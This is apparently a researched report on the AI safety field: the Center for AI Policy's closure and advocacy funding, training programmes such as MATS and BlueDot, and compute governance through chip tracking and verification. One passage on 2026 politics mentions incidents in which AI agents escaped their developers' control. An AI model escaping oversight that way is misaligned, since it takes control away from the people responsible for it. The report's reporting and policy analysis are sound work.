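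The list is not public because many of the organizations on it prefer to keep a low profile, so outsiders can't easily check it. Green-Lowe left out the center's own ten staff because they would probably soon be working in other fields. Including them would lower the ratio to about 3.1, while including British researchers, such as GovAI's 32, would raise it.

The definition of advocacy makes a much bigger difference to the ratio. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for careers in the field, counts writing policy recommendations as advocacy. By that definition, many of the people Green-Lowe counts as researchers would be advocates. Green-Lowe does allow for researchers who also talk to policymakers. If all researchers spent a tenth of their time doing this, and were half as effective as professional advocates, the ratio of researchers to advocates would still be nearly three to one.

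Green-Lowe argues that three governance researchers for every advocate would be too many, because research on governance only helps by making advocates more effective, so its value depends on how many advocates there are. A large building crew can keep a surveyor busy all day, but two people building a house can't spare one of them to survey. Green-Lowe estimates that the average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, so most papers will never reach a staffer unless somebody brings them.

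The analogy works if the field already knows what to build. Green-Lowe thinks the field does know, and listed eleven "orphaned policies" as evidence. These were good ideas that researchers had proposed, often years before, but that nobody had drafted in detail or lobbied for. In 2020, for instance, GovAI suggested that AI companies commit to sharing enormous future profits with the rest of humanity. To Green-Lowe's knowledge, nobody had written the clause a company would need to add to its charter, or asked a company to adopt one. Others had called for a crisis hotline between the US and China, but nobody had worked out who would staff it or what the US should do if China didn't answer. The list also included compulsory insurance for AI developers, an antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety standards, and guaranteed access to models for outside researchers.

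Drafting a bill tends to expose problems that general papers miss. When the center showed people its model bill, they often asked which government department would run the new office. Many people would have suggested NIST, the federal standards agency, but the center's staff found that NIST had no interest in hosting any enforcement. They concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new regulatory office.

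One reply to the list was that a field should propose many more policies than it drafts, because some ideas that sound good turn out to be impractical or harmful, and dropping them early takes less work. This is a fair objection to using the ratio alone as evidence of a gap, but it explains the orphaned policies less convincingly, because most of them had been left undeveloped rather than examined and rejected. The hotline also resembles an item on Muehlhauser's list of "massive gaps", channels for de-escalating a crisis, so a funder who disagreed with Green-Lowe about the center seems to have agreed about at least one missing project.

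### Who judged the applications

Green-Lowe suspected that funders preferred research because most of them had been researchers. To test this, Green-Lowe read the public biographies of grantmakers at five funders: Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. One person clearly had experience of political advocacy, five might have, and ten had a little. Green-Lowe counted each uncertain case as half an expert and each person with a little experience as 15 percent of one, and arrived at the equivalent of 5 advocacy experts and 19 academic-style researchers.

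Green-Lowe, the center's director, also found nobody among the funders who had made grants at a traditional foundation, and blamed this for their informal methods. In an earlier job, Green-Lowe had helped counties award money for homelessness services using published criteria and points for each measurable result. Green-Lowe never learned whether Open Philanthropy was counting the bills the center influenced, or how many it would have expected for $2 million.

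The census shows that few grantmakers had done this kind of work themselves, but not that their backgrounds caused their decisions. Researchers may outnumber advocates among grantmakers because funders hire from the same pool as everyone else in the field. Green-Lowe acknowledges that most of the funders sometimes consulted outside political experts, though some of these seemed rather junior. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose anonymous assessors the census could not cover, backed the center more than once.

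With a scoring system, the center would have learned why it lost, but it is harder to say whether the system would have led to better decisions. Counties can count the homeless people they house, but nobody knows how many meetings with congressional staff it takes to prevent a catastrophe. If a funder awarded points for meetings, applicants would probably hold more of them, whether or not they made a catastrophe less likely.

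### Doubts about the center

Many replies to Green-Lowe's appeal were about the center's own record. One commenter warned of adverse selection. Eight funders had turned the center down, most of them with more private information than an ordinary donor, and funders rarely publish the criticisms they hear. A donor who gives at that point may be the only one who doesn't know what is wrong. Green-Lowe answered that a funder could have settled the matter by naming people the center had offended or explaining why its proposals were unrealistic, but none had.

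Another commenter guessed that the explanation was the departure of Thomas Larsen, the center's co-founder and first chief executive. Larsen was well connected in AI safety and left in spring 2024, less than a year after the launch. According to Green-Lowe, Larsen had found political change harder than expected and doubted the center could succeed in the time left before superintelligence. Green-Lowe agreed that the departure was important information but thought funders had relied on it far too heavily.

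Some people suspected that a conflict of interest kept large donors from giving, since several of them have investments in AI companies or close ties to people who do. But Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, and his money supported the center. A commenter who works in government relations suggested that press coverage linking advocacy groups to their funders might have put donors off. One donor, whose best guess was that the center was the best use of extra money in AI safety, did give $10,000 after sleeping on it.

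The former employee's account is the most damaging to the center, partly because the writer wanted to defend the center. People familiar with the funding world said the center had hired too quickly, put some people in the wrong jobs and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early. The former employee at first believed that funders opposed advocacy in general, but after these conversations came to think that few did, though many set the bar too high, and that the center's own mistakes had mattered more than they first seemed to. Nobody consulted for the piece thought the center had done net harm. The former employee wrote that "we don't really know" whether it had done much good.

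The grantmakers' backgrounds can't explain why the money stopped, because grantmakers were also mostly researchers in 2024, when money was easy to raise. The center's reputation and the US government both changed between then and the closure. The closure is therefore weak evidence that funders neglected advocacy as a whole. The missing endorsements and undrafted policies are better evidence, because they don't depend on how good the center was.

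### What charity law allows

Part of the imbalance comes from US tax law. A 501(c)(3) charity may publish research that takes a firm position on a policy if the research presents the facts fully enough for readers to form their own view. It may lobby for specific bills only as a limited part of its work, and it may not support or oppose candidates. A 501(c)(4) organization, such as the Center for AI Policy, may lobby without limit and do some election work, as long as elections are not its main purpose. A super PAC, a committee that exists to influence elections, can raise and spend unlimited sums if it doesn't coordinate its spending with candidates.

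Donors can deduct gifts to the first kind of organization from their taxable income, so other taxpayers in effect bear part of the cost. The restrictions keep those taxpayers from subsidizing campaigns. A charity that gave too much to a lobbying group could lose its own status, so it can't avoid the rules that way. Foundations, corporate matching schemes and the charitable accounts known as donor-advised funds often can't give to 501(c)(4) groups at all. The former employee estimated that this makes about 38 percent of American giving unavailable to them. Unlike research institutes, advocates need donors who will give without a tax deduction.

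The funders' records are consistent with this. In 2025 Founders Pledge excluded 501(c)(4) groups, the Long-Term Future Fund appeared never to have paid one, and Open Philanthropy had publicly listed only its contribution to Americans for Responsible Innovation. The former employee used such records and one informed person's guess to estimate that 2.5 percent of AI safety spending, or about $20 million of $800 million a year, went to direct advocacy. The former employee gave a wide range of 1 to 15 percent because funders are especially likely to leave political grants unlisted.

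The law makes advocacy money scarcer but doesn't prohibit it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported several 501(c)(4) groups, and the Center for AI Policy raised plenty of money under the same rules a year before it closed.

### The political committees of 2026

By the 2026 congressional elections, money for AI safety politics was much easier to find. The change began when Leading the Future, a super PAC set up to discourage AI regulation, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman.

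*Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in mid-October that Leading the Future had received no new donations in the previous quarter. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after OpenAI staff objected, and Conway reportedly regretted giving. Guardrails Alliance had raised another $1.65 million and spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported. Tomorrow Together, a new committee, announced $4 million in spending. Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave another $3 million to a group supporting Scott Wiener, the California legislator behind SB 1047 and SB 53.

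Hashim and Irwin describe a safety coalition that is willing to outspend Leading the Future. The recent sums they list for the safety side total less than $10 million, while Leading the Future had spent $28.4 million and had over $20 million left, so their figures are better evidence of a change of direction than of a lead. Still, these committees were handling far more money than the Center for AI Policy ever did. Three of the listed transactions were each about as large as its annual budget or larger.

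Political work could clearly absorb much more money than it was getting in 2025, which seems to confirm one part of Green-Lowe's argument. But much of the money that arrived came from people at AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, who wanted to counter the industry's own spending. It did not come because foundations hired political experts or adopted scoring systems, which seems to undermine another part of the argument. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* quotes one donor who cited Leading the Future as a particular reason for contributing.

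These donors bring problems that a foundation would not. METR refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies to protect its independence, while the safety committees accept them. Transformer also criticized some committees for arrangements that hide some donors' identities. An advocacy group is in a weak position to ask AI companies to be open about their models if it won't say who pays for its advertisements.

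Events probably did more than advocates to change politicians' minds. In May 2025 Green-Lowe reported that mentioning a ban on superintelligence research to congressional staff produced blank stares and a quick end to the meeting. By October 2026 Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for a Senate seat in Michigan, was publicly calling for such a ban. By then Leading the Future had even spent $200,000 supporting a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Hashim and Irwin attribute much of the shift to incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control.

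Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy thought Congress would probably act only after a mass movement or a frightening incident, and wanted a finished bill and trusted contacts to be ready when it did. The center closed about a year before the incidents of summer 2026. A super PAC can help elect a sympathetic legislator but doesn't write bills, so election money doesn't replace the center's work. In 2025 the former employee knew of no other advocacy group still developing legislation as ambitious as the center's, and called for a "CAIP 2.0" to take over. The center's internal documents are available to anyone who wants to start one.

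### Advocates who pull in different directions

More advocates won't necessarily have more influence if they ask for different things. In 2025 BlueDot Impact spoke to about 30 people at think tanks, research groups and campaigns, mainly in Britain. Almost every organization wanted more public-facing advocacy. BlueDot also found that groups coordinated through chats, monthly meetings and occasional conversations, but that most didn't know what the others were doing. One group might pay for an expensive opinion poll while another planned a campaign without knowing the results existed.

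Some groups unintentionally undermined each other by making incompatible requests. One interviewee said the British government had come to feel that civil society couldn't agree on what it wanted, which made it easier for ministers to do nothing. The interviewees also disagreed about the government's planned AI bill. Some saw a rare chance to pass a law while ministers were worried about catastrophic risk. Others feared that a weak bill would use up goodwill, or that pushing for a bill would cause the AI Security Institute to lose its privileged access to companies' models.

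That second disagreement is about what would make AI safer, and better communication won't settle it. Green-Lowe, who had tried to coordinate advocates in the US, found that coordination helped somewhat, but that groups with different funders and principles did not drop their own projects to support someone else's. Getting groups to share a library of polls would be much easier than getting them to support the same bill.

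The Pro-Human AI Coalition is the largest attempt at coordination so far, with more than 50 member organizations on four continents. Its co-founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Frank McCourt of Project Liberty, which campaigns for people to control their own data. Members include Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Atlantic Council and AI Safety Asia. One of the coalition's five workstreams is to align state, federal and international policy efforts, and another is to develop and test campaign messages.

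A coalition this broad can show politicians that concern about AI extends well beyond one small community, which the Center for AI Policy always struggled to do. But its members care about data ownership and the distribution of wealth as well as catastrophic risk, and they may find it easiest to agree on language that commits them to little. This happened in a smaller group when about ten civil society organizations, most of which had endorsed a call for international red lines on AI, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. They worried that officials would dismiss the entire submission if it mentioned a danger the officials didn't believe in, so the final text named no specific risk.

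## How field-building programmes were founded

The evaluators and policy groups had to hire people who already understood AI risk, and in 2021 the field had few regular ways of training them. Field-building brings people, skills and institutions into a field. In AI safety it began with reading groups and courses, moved on to research fellowships, and now includes incubators for founders. At the start of November 2026, *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026), a list of ways for outsiders to enter the field, showed about ten programmes and courses with application deadlines that month.

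### From a reading group to a course

Newcomers to a casual AI safety reading group in Cambridge kept dropping out because they couldn't follow the technical papers, while the regulars had to keep explaining the same basic ideas. The founders of BlueDot Impact recall that in 2021 there were no courses, no career paths and few people to talk to. AI Safety Camp had been putting newcomers into small research teams since 2018, but it didn't teach the basics.

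Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, wrote a curriculum, and Dewi Erwan ran it as an online course. The first round, in early 2021, had ten students, who all led AI safety groups elsewhere and were meant to teach later rounds. Within about a year, a single round had around 150 participants and 25 facilitators.

The course began inside a local effective altruism group, and its organizers hadn't planned to found an organization. In *Jamie Bernardi since St John's*, Bernardi recalls intending to run the courses alongside research, until demand grew so sharply that the courses became the main work. The team founded BlueDot in August 2022 with a seed grant because it wanted an organization that could focus solely on courses.

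BlueDot Impact now has more than 10,000 alumni and reports that a quarter of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months. BlueDot decides which roles count as impactful. Many people who sign up for a 25-hour course on AI risk are presumably already considering such roles, so it's hard to know how many careers the course changed.

### MATS

People who finished the Cambridge course had no obvious next step. In late 2021, some students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) started a side project, ML Alignment Theory Scholars (MATS), to help course graduates get from a reading group to paid work on alignment.

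The organizers asked the Cambridge facilitators to name promising participants, interviewed them, and paid the ones they chose to work ten hours a week for six weeks. The only mentor was the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Scholars worked through Hubinger's reading list, and each explained and extended an existing piece of research, usually a forum post. Hubinger used the results to decide who would go on to two months of original research. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff.

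Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts the first grant to the future MATS at $250,000 and dates it to 2019. That date can't be right, because the programme began in late 2021. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, listed a different amount, $195,000, for the two-month programme, paid through a charity called the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* dates that support to November 2021. The letter's details may come from a separate $250,000 grant to the same charity, which paid for engineers at a different research centre.

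Grants to the Berkeley charity and AI Safety Support provided about $1 million for the second cohort and about $3.6 million for the third. The third cohort's funding was about eighteen times what the first had cost. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research* lists a further $23.6 million over two years from May 2025, but the site flags the entry as having failed its source check.

The people running MATS changed just as quickly. Ryan Kidd, a physicist finishing a doctorate in Australia, was one of the first five fellows and sent the organizers a document on how to improve the programme. They invited Kidd to help run the next one. Oliver Zhang, a co-founder, soon left to help start the Center for AI Safety. Kidd has led MATS with Christian Smith since late 2022. The Center for AI Safety then looked for people whom a programme like MATS would miss. In 2023, for example, it ran a fellowship for philosophers.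 It also gave safety researchers free use of a computing cluster.

On Jacob Haimes's podcast *Into AI Safety*, Kidd described how MATS changed the way it chooses mentors. For the second cohort, which had about 30 participants, Kidd picked researchers whose writing had been influential or who happened to work in the same Berkeley office. When MATS got funding for 60 places, this began to seem an arbitrary way to decide which research newcomers to the field would learn. Kidd then set up a selection committee of the experts whom Coefficient consulted, or would have consulted, about its own grants. For a recent summer cohort, about 30 advisers reviewed applications from 275 mentors, and MATS rejected roughly 80 percent of them.

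Kidd thinks the committee is probably the main reason MATS survived when many field-building projects from 2022 did not, because Coefficient liked the system and kept increasing its grants. Haimes was uneasy about this and suggested that MATS was choosing its research to suit its funder. Kidd disagreed, saying that MATS had made these decisions without consulting Coefficient for at least two and a half years. That is a reasonable answer about who decides, but a committee built from a funder's favourite advisers will probably share most of that funder's tastes, whether or not the funder takes part.

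By 2026 MATS had 527 alumni and was moving to three cohorts a year. According to an analysis of its selection process, about 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in the summer. The admission rate was therefore a little over 5 percent, within the 4 to 7 percent range that Coefficient gives. In an earlier comment, Kidd put the rate at about 15 percent. A language model screened out the applicants who clearly fell short and scored the rest. About 600 then applied to individual mentors, who ranked them.

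### What the outcome figures can show

MATS reports that 80 percent of the alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security. About 10 percent have co-founded something, which MATS usually describes as an AI safety startup and Kidd as "orgs or teams". Coefficient's letter repeats the first figure as a sign of how well its early grant turned out. (Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, discloses in a footnote that his wife joined the MATS staff in December 2025.)

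These figures show that many MATS alumni work in the field, but without a comparison group they can't show how many would be there anyway. The way MATS selects people makes this problem worse than usual. Kidd told Haimes that MATS picks the best applicants, meaning those who can lead research soonest, rather than those for whom the programme would make the biggest difference. If a programme admits one applicant in twenty on that basis, most of those admitted should do well even if it teaches them nothing.

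The figures also depend on who answers. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reported that 78 percent of respondents to a survey of the first four cohorts were doing alignment research. Only 72 people, or 46 percent of alumni, had responded, so about 56 of roughly 157 alumni were known to be doing this work. The true share would be 36 percent if none of the non-respondents were doing it and 90 percent if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but people with good news to report are probably more willing to respond.

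MATS's own review of 36 scholars who stayed on for an extension after one 2024 programme is less flattering. Within five months of finishing, 61 percent were working full-time on AI safety. A third of the group were doing independent research, 6 percent had jobs at technical safety organizations, and 17 percent had not found work. Independent researchers count as working in the field, but they often live on short-term grants.

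Alumni also differ on what MATS did for them. In a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, 32 credited it with better research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger résumé, 24 with professional connections, and 21 with a reference from their mentor. New skills add to what the field can do. A stronger résumé may only help its owner get a job that another good candidate would have taken, which would not increase the number of people working in the field.

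MATS could learn much more from comparing its participants with the applicants it narrowly rejected than from a percentage alone. Its mentors' rankings already identify those applicants. Some of them would have gone to a similar fellowship, so the comparison would understate what MATS adds over having no programme at all.

The evidence on founders is better, at least in individual cases. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told MATS that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without the programme. Before taking part in early 2023, Hobbhahn had already paused a doctorate in machine learning and won a grant for safety research. But after the programme, Hobbhahn decided deception was the biggest problem and noticed that nobody was building evaluations for it. Apollo launched that May. Hobbhahn could be wrong about what would have happened without MATS, but few people are in a better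 position to judge.

MATS says its alumni have founded more than 30 initiatives. Some of the best known are no longer independent. Timaeus is now part of Resolution, and Simplex is part of Astera, a larger institute. According to an archived alumni page, Thomas Larsen also went through MATS before founding the Center for AI Policy, which has since closed. Judging a programme by its founders would require knowing how many of their organizations close or merge, as well as how many they start.

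### Filling in around the research fellowship

Once MATS existed, other programmes could aim at people it didn't suit. ARENA, a bootcamp in London, teaches engineers the practical skills for alignment work in four or five weeks. This prepares them to make use of the mentor and research project that MATS gives its fellows. ARENA covers travel, meals and accommodation, and publishes its whole curriculum for anyone who doesn't get a place. At LASR Labs, also in London, small teams take a project from first idea to publication in 13 weeks. SPAR offers part-time, remote research with a mentor.

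Applicants now far outnumber places at this stage. Larkin reports estimates that the selective full-time programmes accept 3 to 10 percent of applicants and the part-time remote ones closer to 20 percent. Anthropic's fellowship accepts about 1.6 percent of more than 2,000 applicants. Research training is no longer a missing function, though there may still be too few places.

Experienced professionals were harder to accommodate, because a lawyer with a mortgage usually can't spend three months in Berkeley on a stipend, as a recent graduate often can. Impact Academy helps such professionals move into AI safety. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, by a contractor who mapped the field for MATS in spring 2026, called recruiting a lawyer or an actuary "a great idea and a serious lift". Most career-changers the contractor had seen were programmers, people straight out of education, or people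 who already knew the community.

MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* describes the three tracks of a newer residency. The Bridge track is for academics and professionals who have deep expertise but lack contacts in AI safety, a record of work in it, or time to find where they would be useful. It lasts from six months to two years and includes help finding a job at the end. According to Larkin, the residency pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year and takes at most 30 residents a year across all three tracks. A MATS fellow's stipend is about $12,500 for ten weeks. The difference in cost probably explains much of why the residency came later and is still small.

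### Help for founders

The path to becoming a researcher is fairly clear. As Kidd explained to Haimes, a researcher can publish a good paper, get a reference from a well-known colleague and apply for money. Would-be founders have no equivalent path, and may struggle even to find out whose opinion a funder will ask for. Funders may offer three to six months of seed money, but usually to people recommended by someone the funders trust.

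Several incubators now try to supply that recommendation, along with advice and initial contacts. Catalyze Impact, which Kidd has advised for years, works with people starting AI safety nonprofits. Seldon Lab had run its first cohort by the time of the interview. In autumn 2026 MATS opened a founding and field-building track, and BlueDot was taking applications for an "incubator week" in San Francisco that November.

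The Generator Residency is for generalists, people with the skills to run a programme or an organization rather than do research. It is a joint project of the Berkeley research centre Constellation and of Kairos, which started in mid-2024 by supporting university groups and later took over SPAR. Larkin lists two programmes that have already come out of the residency, M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and Longitude, which runs an intensive course in Washington for technical people moving into policy.

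So far the incubators have produced less than the research fellowships. MATS was designed to train researchers, yet it has led to 30 or more initiatives, though it started several years earlier. Commercial accelerators have also helped: the alumni behind Theorem and Atla AI built their startups through Y Combinator. If incubators mainly work by vouching for people, it is unclear, as with MATS, whether their founders would have managed without them.

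M3 and Longitude are useful additions, especially as both serve people with established skills. But both are training programmes that came out of a training programme. Two cases don't prove much, but new founders may keep choosing the kind of organization they have just seen from the inside. If they do, incubators will produce far more fellowships than incident-reporting bodies.

### Why this area filled faster than others

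A training programme is cheap to start. MATS needed $195,000, one mentor and some students with spare time, whereas CSET, the Georgetown policy centre, began with $55 million. Programmes can also be cheap to expand. Kairos, which had only three staff in January 2026, chose programmes in which each extra participant costs little.

The first version of a programme also doesn't have to be very good. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya argues from experience on Coefficient's capacity-building team that events and programmes can change careers without being exceptionally good. Asya guesses that people who have only read about the subject online start to take a career change seriously when they meet others at a similar stage. By contrast, a mediocre evaluation of a dangerous model could do harm by reassuring people.

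Field-building programmes are easy to copy, and the people who run them encourage it. ARENA's curriculum is public. Kidd has advised SPAR, Catalyze and several other programmes. He also gives them the names of mentors whom MATS thought good enough but had no room for. Former MATS staff helped relaunch the Astra Fellowship, which competes with MATS for some applicants. Research labs and advocacy groups have much more reason to guard their methods and contacts.

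Organizers of field-building programmes can quickly tell whether something seems to be working, because they can count papers and job offers within a few months. The Center for AI Policy could only count meetings, without being sure they had any effect. Counts of papers and job offers are poor evidence of what a programme adds, as MATS's figures show, but grantmakers can consider them when deciding whether to renew funding.

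Each cohort also contains people who could run the next programme. Kidd is one example. Claire Short, who also went through MATS, joined its staff and founded Athena, a mentorship programme for women, although Kidd believed Athena was no longer running.

This work would have mattered less without a funder that wanted it done. Asya's team has 11 staff, a third of Coefficient's AI grantmakers, and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. A 2023 survey also gave the team reason to believe in what it was funding. It asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most shaped their careers. Without prompting, 60 percent named a programme or organization that the team funded among their top four influences. University groups came up most often, at 25 percent, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20 percent. MATS and the online version of the Cambridge course, both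 still new, had about 2 percent each.

The survey is decent evidence that this kind of effort influences career choices. It is much weaker evidence of the success rate, because Coefficient chose respondents who were already in the field or close to it, and so would have missed most people who attended the same groups and then did something else.

Training programmes also faced fewer obstacles from outsiders. Unlike METR, they don't need an AI company's permission to operate, and US charity law restricts them far less than it restricts lobbying. Most of the projects that would fill the gaps on Muehlhauser's list lack these advantages. For example, a channel for de-escalating a crisis between two governments can't be piloted with five students and a reading list, as a training programme can.

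### People the programmes turn away

Some people in the field thought it was growing too fast. Kidd recalled a memo from the early years of MATS which argued that recruiting many weaker researchers would dilute a small community, and that the research its first newcomers learned would shape it for a long time. Kidd disagreed with parts of the memo but took the second point seriously, and it was one reason for setting up the mentor committee. Asya acknowledges that field-building can do harm in other ways, such as misrepresenting the field's ideas to a wide audience or giving influence to people who misuse it, but thinks the benefits have been substantially larger.

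Haimes also worried that courses and university groups persuade thousands of people that AI may be catastrophic and that they should work on it, but most of them then can't get into the programmes that lead to jobs. People who can't move to Berkeley or London are in an even worse position. Kidd replied that MATS accepts some remote participants and tries to train people who will mentor others elsewhere. Many alumni, for example, have led projects at AI Safety Camp or SPAR, which take people who couldn't get into MATS or couldn't leave home for it.

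MATS alone turned down about 2,000 people in one summer. Kidd attributes this to a shortage of mentors in the field. But MATS has also had at least a hundred mentors at a time who met its standard but whom it couldn't take, which suggests that MATS itself is limited at least partly by a shortage of places.

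## How compute governance became a field of work

Compute governance is the use of AI chips and data centres to monitor, verify or restrict AI development. Starting the field cost little more than starting a training programme, because it needed only a few researchers to write papers. Turning the papers into working devices, which takes hardware engineers, expensive equipment and help from chip makers and governments, has gone much more slowly.

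### Why chips offer a handle

A government that wanted to supervise AI development could try to control data, algorithms, trained models or computing power. The first three are information, which anyone with a copy can duplicate, but computing power comes from physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) lists four properties that make computing power easier to govern. Training an advanced model often takes thousands of specialized chips in a data centre that draws a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Sellers can refuse to supply chips. Regulators can count chips and measure how much computing they do. Finally, a few firms dominate production. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

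Counting chips shows how much computing someone could do, but not what they are computing. Nuclear inspectors can test for enriched uranium, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors at an AI data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes permitted computations from prohibited ones. The same chips could be used to answer customers' questions in the morning and to train a banned model in the afternoon. Compute governance therefore has to establish both where chips are and what they are being used for, and the first has turned out to be much easier.

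### Papers before programmes

For several years, only a few people researched compute governance, and they worked at institutes with broader missions. At Georgetown's CSET, Saif Khan mapped the supply chain for AI chips. At GovAI, Lennart Heim and a few colleagues studied how computing power could be used as a policy tool.

They needed measurements, because a law that applies only to the largest training runs has to include a size threshold. The EU's AI Act now sets one at 10^25 calculations. In early 2022 Heim, Jaime Sevilla and four co-authors estimated that the computing used to train notable AI models had doubled about every six months since 2010. Sevilla went on to lead Epoch AI, a nonprofit founded in 2022 that collects such figures. Another co-author, Marius Hobbhahn, founded Apollo Research in 2023.

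Measurement is now one of the best-funded parts of compute governance. In 2026 Coefficient Giving renewed its support for Epoch AI with $68 million over three years, more than double what it had given in the previous four years, though the money also pays for work on benchmarks and economics. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a separate grant of $2.74 million in March 2026 for a public tracker of data centres.

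### The export controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. The rule defined "advanced" by how fast a chip calculates and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions of its chips with slower connections, and the department rewrote the rule a year later. Setting a good threshold, or foreseeing how a company would get round it, required understanding trade law, chip design and how companies train large models. Very few people understood all three, and some of those who came close had been studying computing power because they worried about catastrophic risks.

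The controls had some connection to the field. Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, worked on technology policy in the White House in 2021 and 2022, and left to run RAND three months before the rule came out. But whatever officials thought about AI catastrophes, they now wanted answers about chips for national security reasons. This gave compute researchers a ready audience that advocates for AI safety legislation lacked.

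Think tanks responded with programmes and papers. In 2024 RAND published a study by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues on building controls into chips, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published another by Onni Aarne and colleagues. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published a review by Asher Brass and Aarne of ways to check where chips are. Aarne co-wrote two of the three, which suggests the field was still small. It appeared larger a year later, when *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, listed more than 20 affiliations for its authors, including CNAS, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a centre for nuclear nonproliferation studies.

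Both the timing and the content of the early work suggest that export controls drew organizations in. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* summarizes a report that proposed chip-based controls mainly as a way to strengthen US export controls, and discussed multilateral agreements as a further use. This order of priorities probably brought the idea attention sooner than a focus on treaties would have, but China has obvious reasons to distrust a device that Americans first designed to keep chips out of China.

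### Checking where the chips are

Chip smuggling kept up the demand for expertise. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The figure is very uncertain because it extrapolates from detected smuggling.

Researchers favour a method of checking a chip's location that relies on the speed of signals. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 500 kilometres of cable away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signals travel faster. However, someone who extracts the key could have another machine answer from a permitted location.

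Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who with two CSET colleagues compared five kinds of location check, including video inspections and inventory software. Only physical inspections and signal timing met all their criteria for accuracy and security. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing did. They still think signal timing has serious limitations and would use inspections to follow up on its leads.

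Congress may soon require something of this kind. The Chip Security Act, which legislators were negotiating in late 2026 as part of the annual defence bill, would require exporters, within a year of its enactment, to fit advanced chips with a way to detect diversion. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) disclaims any legal expertise but identifies a plausible weakness in the act. The Commerce Department could settle for "periodic" audits, and a smuggler who knows when the auditors are coming could move the chips back in time.

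Lucid Computing is a start-up in this market. According to MATS's *Lucid Computing*, it builds computing clusters that produce cryptographic evidence of where and how a piece of AI work ran, and contributes to an open standard for proving which country a chip is in. Its chief executive, Kristian Rönn, once worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. Lucid could sell its technology without waiting for a law or treaty, because it could interest companies that promise to keep customers' data in a particular country.

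### What verifying an agreement would take

If the US and China agreed to pause training more capable models but keep serving existing ones, checking that they complied would take roughly six steps.

1. The governments choose a rule that inspectors can check. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes a rule that monitored chips may only run permitted models from one that allows training within limits, such as a cap on total calculations. Checking the limits is probably harder, but some training could continue. Many research groups work on this step. In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, on what the two countries could realistically verify.
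2. Each country declares its chips and data centres, and the other looks for any it left out. Epoch's tracker helps with large sites, but intelligence agencies would have to do most of the searching.
3. Data centre operators log what every chip does. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, has proposed a system for this.
4. Inspectors check the logs against what the chips really did. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, and Lucid are both working on this.
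5. Engineers protect the checking devices against tampering, and others try to break them. Lucid offers MATS fellows projects of this kind, and Longview Philanthropy invited proposals in 2025.
6. A body that both governments trust reads the results and reports violations. No such inspectorate exists. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals worth about $10 million in autumn 2026, suggests that countries other than the US and China could be neutral parties in verification, but it covers many other subjects as well.

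So by late 2026 most of the steps had somebody working on them, but the work was mostly papers, proposals and pilots.

The log in step 3 may sound like paperwork, but Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every restriction short of switching the chips off depends on it. A company that wanted to cheat would do the forbidden work on computing power that nobody was watching, so inspectors must be able to account for all of it. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have each company record the chip-hours behind every piece of work, along with details such as the model and the kind of task. They admit that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but think that further measures could keep the error to about 6 percent. (Thomas Larsen also co-founded the Center for AI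 Policy.)

### From papers to devices

The most direct way to check a log is to repeat some of the work it records. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that developers save records during training so that an inspector could rerun parts of the training and compare the results. Amodo is applying a similar idea to models in use. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, its pilot runs on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and uses network taps, which copy the traffic going in and out. A verifier can run the declared model on a sample of the recorded inputs and check whether the outputs match. This check can't detect other work that never crosses the network, so Amodo is also studying power use and ways to wipe a chip's memory.

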